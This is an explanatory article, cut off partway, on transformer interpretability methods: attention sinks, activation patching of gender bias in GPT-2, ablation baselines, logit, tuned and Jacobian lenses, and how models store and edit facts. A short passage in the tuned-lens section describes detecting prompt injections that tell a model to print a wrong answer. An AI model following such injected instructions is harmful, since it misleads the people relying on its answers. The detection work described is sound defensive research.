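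*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a recent example from a transformer, studies instructions not to use a certain word. When the model was most likely to use the word, attention did not distinguish failures from successes. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded.

### Weighting the vectors as well

An attention weight is only half of what a head adds to the stream. In the formula for a head's output, each weight A(t, s) multiplies a vector, W x(s), and the heat maps leave this vector out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product:

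contribution of token s = A(t, s) × length of W x(s)

Suppose a head gives weight 0.8 to a separator whose vector has length 0.05, and weight 0.1 to a verb whose vector has length 2. The separator contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the verb contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. A heat map would show eight times as much attention on the separator, although the verb contributes five times as much to the head's output.

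Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had collected. The separator still had very large weights, but its contribution was small. The more weight it received, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), whereas for ordinary words the two were almost unrelated (−0.06). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although both received about the same attention weight. BERT therefore limits the influence of uninformative words in a way that is not visible in its attention patterns.

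Kobayashi and colleagues also used attention in a German–English translation model to match each English word with its German source. Correcting for vector lengths reduced the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%.

Length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. In the two-dimensional model from the first section, a head that added (5, 0) would make a large contribution without changing the logit difference between "are" and "is". Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions can also cancel.

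### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws a lot of attention but has little meaning. Sinks are common in current language models, where they usually form on the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B (*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, 2025).

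A sink is useful because a head's weights must add up to 1, so the head can't simply give every token a weight of zero. If the sink's vector is close to zero, the weight it receives is effectively discarded. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the result as an implicit gate:

head output ≈ (1 − weight on the sink) × weighted average of the other vectors

The head adds 90% of that average to the stream when the weight on the sink is 0.1, but only 5% when the weight is 0.95.

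Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that gives most of its weight to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head changes the residual stream substantially when it attends to an apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the first token. BERT's direct-object head appears to use the separator as this head uses the first token.

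It may be useful for a head to do nothing, because every active head mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing in a deep model can make the tokens' vectors too similar. Barbero and colleagues replaced a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" with "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma when they removed the beginning marker. However, Gemma normally relies on that marker, so part of the effect may come from the unfamiliar input.

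*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) linked extremely large activations in BERT and other models to attention heads that learn to leave the residual stream unchanged. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so training keeps increasing its inputs to bring the output closer to zero. The researchers tested two changes to attention that make it easier for a head to do nothing. Models trained with either change had much smaller outlier activations and performed as well as the unmodified models, or sometimes better.

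Which token becomes the sink depends on the architecture. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average over several vectors. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that this makes the first token's vector stand out from the others. In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. Clark and colleagues guessed that its heads use the separator as the sink because it is always present and never hidden during training.

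A sink may still have some effect. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the sink's vector in five open models was short but pointed in an unusual direction. *Attention Sinks* (2025) gives a mathematical construction in which a separator marks the tokens that attend to it, and a later layer uses the mark.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) showed that similar attention patterns can also come from different computations. In transformers that process images, some sinks had vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting these vectors to zero made little difference, but replacing them with ordinary vectors disrupted the model, as expected of a no-op. Other sinks had vectors of normal length and added the same information to many positions, and removing their contribution did affect the model. The short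 separator vectors in BERT suggest a no-op, but Fesser and colleagues ran these interventions only on image models.

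## Gender bias in GPT-2: testing neurons and heads by intervention

Attention patterns and probes do not establish which parts of a model cause a particular output. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) tested which parts of GPT-2 cause gender bias in its predictions of pronouns. After "The nurse said that", for example, GPT-2 gives "she" a much higher probability than "he".

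Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may improve a patient's health directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The aspirin is a mediator. In the GPT-2 study, the cause is a change to the sentence, and the mediator is a neuron or attention head. Researchers can run the model as often as they like with and without the change, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

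### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues measured the model's preference as a ratio of two probabilities:

y = P("he") / P("she")

For professions with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", they inverted the ratio, so a value below 1 always indicates a stereotyped prediction. In their example, the probability after "The nurse said that" was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", so y was about 0.14. After "The man said that", it was 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", so y was about 13.1.

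For a component z, the three effects are

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect is the relative change in y when "man" replaces "nurse", here 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The direct effect is the change that remains when z keeps its old activation, so it covers every route that avoids z. The indirect effect is the change when the sentence stays the same and only z changes. Researchers measure it by activation patching. They record z's activation on "The man said that", insert it into a run on "The nurse said that", and compare the new y with the old one. If the patch raised y from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. Vig and colleagues averaged the result over many sentences.

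The total effect on these sentences measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a y of 1 on the first sentence, but it should still predict "he" after "The man said that". If y rose to 13.1 with "man", the total effect for this unbiased model would be 12.1. A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry ordinary information about grammatical gender as well as a stereotype.

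### A few heads and coordinates

Vig and colleagues tested neurons on 2,873 sentences, made by combining 17 templates with 169 professions. They used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the vector that each layer produces for the profession word, not the hidden units of an MLP layer.

The researchers studied attention heads with two existing collections of sentences, Winobias and Winogender. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the two continuations are "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured how the odds of the continuations changed. An unbiased model would have a total effect of zero, which makes this a cleaner test of stereotypes. They used a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words as the mediator.

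| Model | Parameters | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 0.12 | 130.86 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 112.28 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 115.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 96.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 225.22 |

The effect on Winobias mostly grew with model size. This result excludes sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive total effect. With all 160 sentences included, the effect for GPT-2 small falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

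In GPT-2 small, the heads with large indirect effects were mostly in the middle layers. Changing 10 of the 144 heads together had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads could still have had effects that cancelled out, since many heads reduced the total. For example, if five heads had effects of 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the first head alone would match the total of 3.

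Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of these neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The design of the experiment partly explains this, because the two sentences differ only in the profession word, and replacing that word's whole embedding is the same as changing the word.

Heads and neurons also differed in how their effects combined. The indirect effects of individual heads added up to nearly the effect of changing all heads at once, with a gap of at most 11.3%. In GPT-2 small, the effects of individual neurons added up to only 4.0, but changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3, so testing them one at a time missed most of their joint effect.

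Vig and colleagues found similar patterns among the heads of two other models that predict text from left to right. Results for BERT and its relatives were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored the continuations. The researchers also tested "they" as a neutral pronoun, with "person" replacing the profession. These effects were smaller and more evenly spread across the layers of GPT-2 medium.

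### A cause without a mechanism

In GPT-2 small, the head with one of the largest effects on Winobias attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype. Vig had linked this head to pronouns in 2019 by looking at its attention pattern. The intervention added evidence that the pattern changes the model's output. It did not show how the head matches "she" with "nurse". That would require finding what the head's query and key vectors respond to and which earlier components supply that information.

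A later paper, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023), used mediation analysis and two other methods to search GPT-2 small for heads that bring gender information to the last position. In "The nurse said that", the last word has no information about gender, so attention has to bring it from earlier words. Other researchers adapted the intervention to look for stored facts and called it causal tracing.

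### Choosing the replacement

Vig and colleagues took each replacement activation from a closely matched sentence. Such a sentence is not always available, and researchers often use zero or an average activation instead. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably. Li and Janson (2024) found this in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* when they compared several replacements in GPT-2 small. Their prompts had the form "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct continuation is "John". They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

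They also proposed a new replacement, the constant that does the least damage on average, which they found by gradient descent. For the median component, the table compares the damage from this optimal constant with the damage from each other method. It also gives the rank correlation between each method and patching from a matched prompt with different names.

| Replacement activation | Damage from the optimal constant, as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
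|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average over prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing its output with the optimal constant. Both remove all the component's information about the prompt, so Li and Janson conclude that the extra damage comes from the inserted value, which can make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. They call this "spoofing". Their method reduces spoofing but may not eliminate it, since even the best constant may convey some misleading information.

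Zero and mean ablation give similar results in some models but not in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that respond to grammar. The performance drops they caused had a correlation of only 0.541 in GPT-2, but at least 0.988 in Llama, Mistral and three other models. In those five models the average activation is close to zero, so the two methods insert nearly the same value.

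That study also shows why ablation needs a comparison with random components. Mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of randomly chosen units lowered it by 5.82%. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer difference. Removing five selected heads from Llama 3.1 8B cut performance on school maths problems by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, while removing five random heads cut it by only 6%.

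Patching requires a similar choice of second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared swapping a word with adding random noise to its embedding, as causal tracing does. The noise was large, at three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Swapping a word keeps the prompt ordinary and supplies a definite wrong answer, so the logit difference is easy to define.

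### Patching a single direction

A feature may lie along a direction that combines many neurons. To test such a direction, researchers can replace only the part of an activation that lies along it. If v is a vector of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

new activation = b + (v · a − v · b) v

where a and b are the original activations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

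Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The output is always x, and h3 carries it. h1 varies with x but has no effect on the output, while h2 could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change h3. The patch works because the difference in h1 between the two inputs makes h2 nonzero.

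MLP layers leave a lot of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each one has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used prompts with two names, like those above, and trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to carry the order of the names. On new prompts, patching this direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. When they first deleted the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP layer slightly increased the difference, by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, with reductions of 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

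Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the deletion check to h3, the value that carries the input in the toy network. Part of this direction also has no effect on the output, because changes in h2 and h3 can cancel. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject h3. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the MLP direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it probably would not work for other pairs.

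The toy calculation is a good reason not to rely on the deletion check alone. But Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, which can't contain anything learned about names, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a position has to pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it. The two groups agree on the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues also found a direction for name order. Patching it gave the expected name 70% of the time.

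### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

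Their remedy is to apply the same method to many random copies of the network and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on 100 random networks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only in the middle layers. Probes can do well on a random network because much of the information is already in the words, and random layers do not destroy it. The test therefore separates what training added from what was in the input.

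Vig and colleagues had included one such control, GPT-2 small with random weights. Its total effect on the professions was 0.12, compared with 112.28 after training, and its indirect effects were not concentrated in a few heads. On Winobias the gap was much smaller, 0.07 compared with 0.25. Leaving out sentences with negative effects may have raised both figures, because the average of the remaining effects is positive even if a model has no consistent preference.

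Incompatible explanations can pass the same test, for example when either of two pathways is enough to produce an output. Méloux and colleagues recommend using more varied interventions to tell such explanations apart, and reporting all the explanations that still fit.

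## The logit lens: reading predictions from the residual stream

Activation patching measures whether an activation matters, but it does not translate the activation into anything a person can read. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), described a simple way to do this for the residual stream. A model normally applies its last two steps, normalisation and unembedding, only to the stream after the final block. Nostalgebraist applied them after every block of GPT-2:

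logits after block i = U · norm(r(i))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. After the last block, the formula gives the model's real output. After an earlier block, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining blocks added nothing. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

We can apply the lens to the two-dimensional model from the first section, again ignoring normalisation. The logit difference between "are" and "is" was −1 after the embedding, 1 after the attention head and 2 after the neuron. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens would show the probability of "are" rising from 27% to 73% and then to 88%.

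### Guesses that settle with depth

Nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the first few layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense. After that, it was often a plausible word of the right type, and by the middle layers the model's final choice was usually among the top candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor"), but later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". The lens shows the model's own prediction even when that prediction is wrong. After "model with 175", the guess changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continued with "billion".

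Another prompt gave one meaning of "plasma" and then began a similar sentence about its other uses, stopping just before the word would appear again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low through most of the network and reached the top only in the last few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the lens shows guesses about the next word, yet "plasma" itself kept an unusually high rank. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so later layers can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other text did not fit this explanation.

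### Why it can work

A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the residual stream at every block. The logit lens would produce gibberish on such a model, because it assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end.

Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why trained models might keep their directions stable. First, each layer only adds to the stream, so whatever it does not change stays in the same coordinates. Second, training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, the penalty is 1 for a single weight of 1 but 0.1 in total for ten weights of 0.1.

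*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to this picture of gradual refinement. Removing a single layer from Pythia 6.9B, an open model, did serious damage only if it was the first layer. In at least 95% of cases, a layer's output also pointed in a direction that reduces prediction error, though the alignment was weak.

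### Splitting a logit into its parts

The final stream is a sum, so researchers can also split a logit into one term for each component. The normalisation divides the stream by a number s that measures its size. (It also involves some fixed operations, which one can fold into the unembedding.) If u is a token's unembedding vector, then, apart from a constant,

logit = u · r(final) / s = u · embedding / s + Σ u · head output / s + Σ u · MLP output / s

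The first sum runs over all attention heads and the second over all MLP layers. This method is called direct logit attribution. In an invented model with one head and one MLP layer, let u be (10, 5) and s be the length of the final stream.

| Component | Vector added | u · vector | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 1) | 25 | 5 |
| Attention head | (2, −1) | 15 | 3 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 4) | 10 | 2 |
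| Sum | (3, 4) | 50 | 10 |

The final stream, (3, 4), has length 5, so each contribution is the dot product divided by 5.

This calculation treats the normalisation factor s as fixed, although s depends on all three vectors. Suppose we remove the MLP layer. With s fixed at 5, the logit should fall from 10 to 8. But the stream is now (4, 0), which has length 4, so the real logit is 40 / 4 = 10, the same as before. The attribution correctly divides up the model's logit, but it doesn't always predict the effect of an ablation.

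In a model with hundreds of components, removing one usually changes s much less. One exception is the last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium that makes predictions less certain by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Direct logit attribution would attribute almost no effect to that neuron. The method also leaves out indirect effects, such as a head's influence through a later neuron.

### Where the logit lens fails

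Even in GPT-2, some of the early layers' predictions had no apparent connection to the text, such as "Garland". Other models were much harder to read. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the current input token rather than a plausible next token.

The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging its predictions over a large body of text and comparing the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages, which would be zero if they were identical, was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one 75 times larger than the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token's probability may therefore rise from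 one layer to the next because the lens's bias changes, not because of anything in the text.

Another limitation is that the method always produces a ranked list of tokens, even when a vector mostly contains information unrelated to the next token. Nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only part of what the activations contain.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens replaces the outputs of all remaining layers with zero. Belrose and colleagues pointed out that these outputs may be far from zero on average, and that the stream's coordinates drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

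logits after block i = U · norm(A(i) r(i) + b(i))

The vector b(i) stands in for the average output of the skipped layers, and the matrix A(i) converts the coordinates of layer i into those of the final layer. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained A(i) and b(i) to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Training the lens for every layer of a model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

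The tuned lens had a much smaller bias, and it predicted real text better than the logit lens in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The team used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which in this case were added instructions to print a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where guessing would score 0.5. However, a standard method that used the middle layer's activations without a lens was also perfect on those five tasks.

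Like a probe, a trained lens can add information of its own. Belrose and colleagues responded that they had trained their lens on the model's own output, not on human labels, so training did not reward it for learning anything the model had not learned. They also found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens and ablated them in the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

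These answers don't fully meet the objection. Even if the lens uses only information that matters to the model, it may predict the final answer before the model has computed it, by learning which answers tend to follow from an early clue. Later experiments found this problem.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked what a small change to the stream in the middle of the network does to the stream at the end. A Jacobian is a matrix that answers this question. Each entry is the change in one final coordinate per unit of change in one earlier coordinate. The Jacobian varies with the text, so they averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

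J(i) = average of ∂r(final, t′) / ∂r(i, t)

logits after block i = U · norm(J(i) r(i))

The average covers all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model may produce much later. If J(i) is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

For example, suppose a middle layer represents Mars as (1, 0), while the unembedding vector for "Mars" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "Mars" a score of 0. If later layers typically add three times the first coordinate to the second, J(i) turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), and the score before normalisation is 3.

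Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out that a description referred to Mars and then give the planet's colour. Layer numbers in the table are percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | What replaces the remaining layers | Top tokens on the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
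| Tuned lens | A correction trained to match the final output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | The average effect of small changes | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens showed the answer early but did not show the intermediate step. In the first third of the network, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b(i), which is the same for every input.

They repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens found these concepts most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. The tuned lens did worst. To check whether the model uses each lens's directions, they swapped one intermediate concept for another along those directions. The final answer changed to match the new concept much more often with the J-lens than with the other two.

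Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, suggests why a derivative works better than a trained correction. Training can pick up anything that predicts the final layer, including ideas the model has yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger much further processing. Nanda also notes that the J-lens only mildly outperforms the logit lens on these tests if it leaves out later positions, so much of its advantage comes from words the model might say later. Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using just 25 prompts.

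The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, as its inventors report. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a test by a self-described beginner, also found that the J-lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did, at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That result is consistent with the Anthropic paper, but the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The test did not look for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. It remains unclear how useful the J-lens is for small models.

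The J-lens has other weaknesses. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and some later ones also make no sense. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that because the model is nonlinear, the Jacobian varies with the prompt and the position, so an average may describe a particular text poorly. The J-lens also has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues approximated activations with a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, the approximation accounted for at most 10% of the variance.

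### A word without its origin

All three lenses show which tokens a vector promotes, but not how the model computed the vector. If "Mars" appears in a middle layer, the reading is the same whether an attention head copied it from an earlier word or an MLP layer retrieved it from a description. Nanda therefore describes the J-lens as a method for finding a model's variables, not its algorithms. A reading also doesn't show whether later layers use the information, which is why Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues needed the swaps.

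Direct logit attribution goes a step further by identifying the head or MLP layer that wrote the vector. To learn what activated that component, researchers also have to examine its inputs. For a single neuron, they can use the logit lens or the J-lens to find the tokens its output vector promotes, then compare those tokens with the texts that activate the neuron.

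## Factual recall: feed-forward neurons as memories

A language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" must have stored the answer in its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers looked for such facts mainly in the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

### Neurons as keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared an MLP layer to a lookup table. They wrote the layer as

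FF(x) = f(xK)V

Each column of K is one neuron's input vector, called its key, and the corresponding row of V is the neuron's output vector, called its value. These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads. When the stream x matches a key, the neuron activates and adds its value to the stream. In the simplest case, one key would match mentions of the Eiffel Tower, and the neuron's value would raise the logit of "Paris".

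To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer at random and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65% to 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". Patterns in the later layers had more to do with meaning, such as a text being about television shows. Only one student judged each neuron, and the sentence beginnings that activate a neuron most may not be typical of the others that activate it.

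The researchers read the values the way the logit lens reads the stream, by multiplying them by the unembedding. They then checked whether each value's top token matched the next word in the text that most activated its neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is still small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In one of the clearest cases, a neuron in layer 15 promoted "each", which was the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that activated it most, including one that began "But when bees and wasps resemble".

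A single neuron usually does not determine what its layer adds. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron.

### Values as concepts

A value may promote a group of related words instead of one next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) therefore asked annotators to look for patterns in the 30 tokens that each value promotes most. One value in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi".

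In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top tokens fitted a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The results for random vectors show how easily people find patterns in lists of words, although in the Wikipedia model all the patterns found for random vectors were groups of names.

Geva and colleagues then asked whether neurons mostly promote good candidates or eliminate bad ones. They scored each neuron by its direct contribution to a token's logit, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by the dot product of its value and the token's unembedding vector. When a layer of a larger GPT-2 moved the model's final choice into first place, the layer's ten strongest neurons gave that token an average score of 1.3. When the leading token dropped sharply in the ranking, its average score from those neurons was 0.1, so it usually lost its place because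 neurons promoted other tokens more.

In a test of the values by intervention, increasing the activations of 10 neurons reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. This is evidence that researchers can use the vocabulary reading to control a model's style, but it does not show where a particular fact is stored.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for individual facts in BERT. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron's contribution to the correct answer:

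Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα, with α going from 0 to 1

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation at the blank, and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the researchers set the activation to w. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation grows from zero to its normal value. If nothing else is altered, the result equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability drops when the neuron is ablated. For example, if "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the neuron, the score is 0.15. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

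A neuron with a high score might respond to the wording of a prompt rather than the fact. To filter out such neurons, the researchers used about nine different prompts per fact. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum, then kept only those that most of the prompts had in common. They called these knowledge neurons.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. This number partly reflects the procedure, which adjusted the filter until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

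Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The same changes to neurons chosen by their activation alone shifted the probability by less than 2%. The knowledge neurons therefore contribute to the answer, but a 29% reduction lowers a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.43, so much of the information must come from elsewhere.

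Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value of each knowledge neuron and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the positions and layers where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They adapted the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used on gender bias. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

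1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one internal state with its saved value from the clean run.

The effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. For example, if restoring a state raises the probability of "Seattle" from 1% to 31%, its effect is 30 percentage points.

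Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues tested MLP and attention layers separately at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and was only 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

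In a further test, they restored a state but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they work through later MLP layers. Doing the same with the attention outputs did not produce a similar change.

Based on these results, they proposed that the middle MLP layers detect the subject as the model processes the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and add its properties to the stream. Attention later copies the relevant property, "Paris", to the end of the prompt. Dai and colleagues had found their neurons in the top layers, but they had examined only the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer. The two studies may therefore have found different stages of recall.

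### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP layer stores the association between a subject and its properties, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP layer's second matrix, W, as a memory in which the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations, not a single neuron. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it would work as follows:

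1. **Find the key.** Run the model on "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random texts, and average the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the name. The result is the vector k.
2. **Find the value.** Use gradient descent to search for an output vector v that makes the model predict "Rome". A penalty keeps its predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the originals, so that the tower remains a tower.
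3. **Change the weights.** Replace W with a new matrix that turns k into v:

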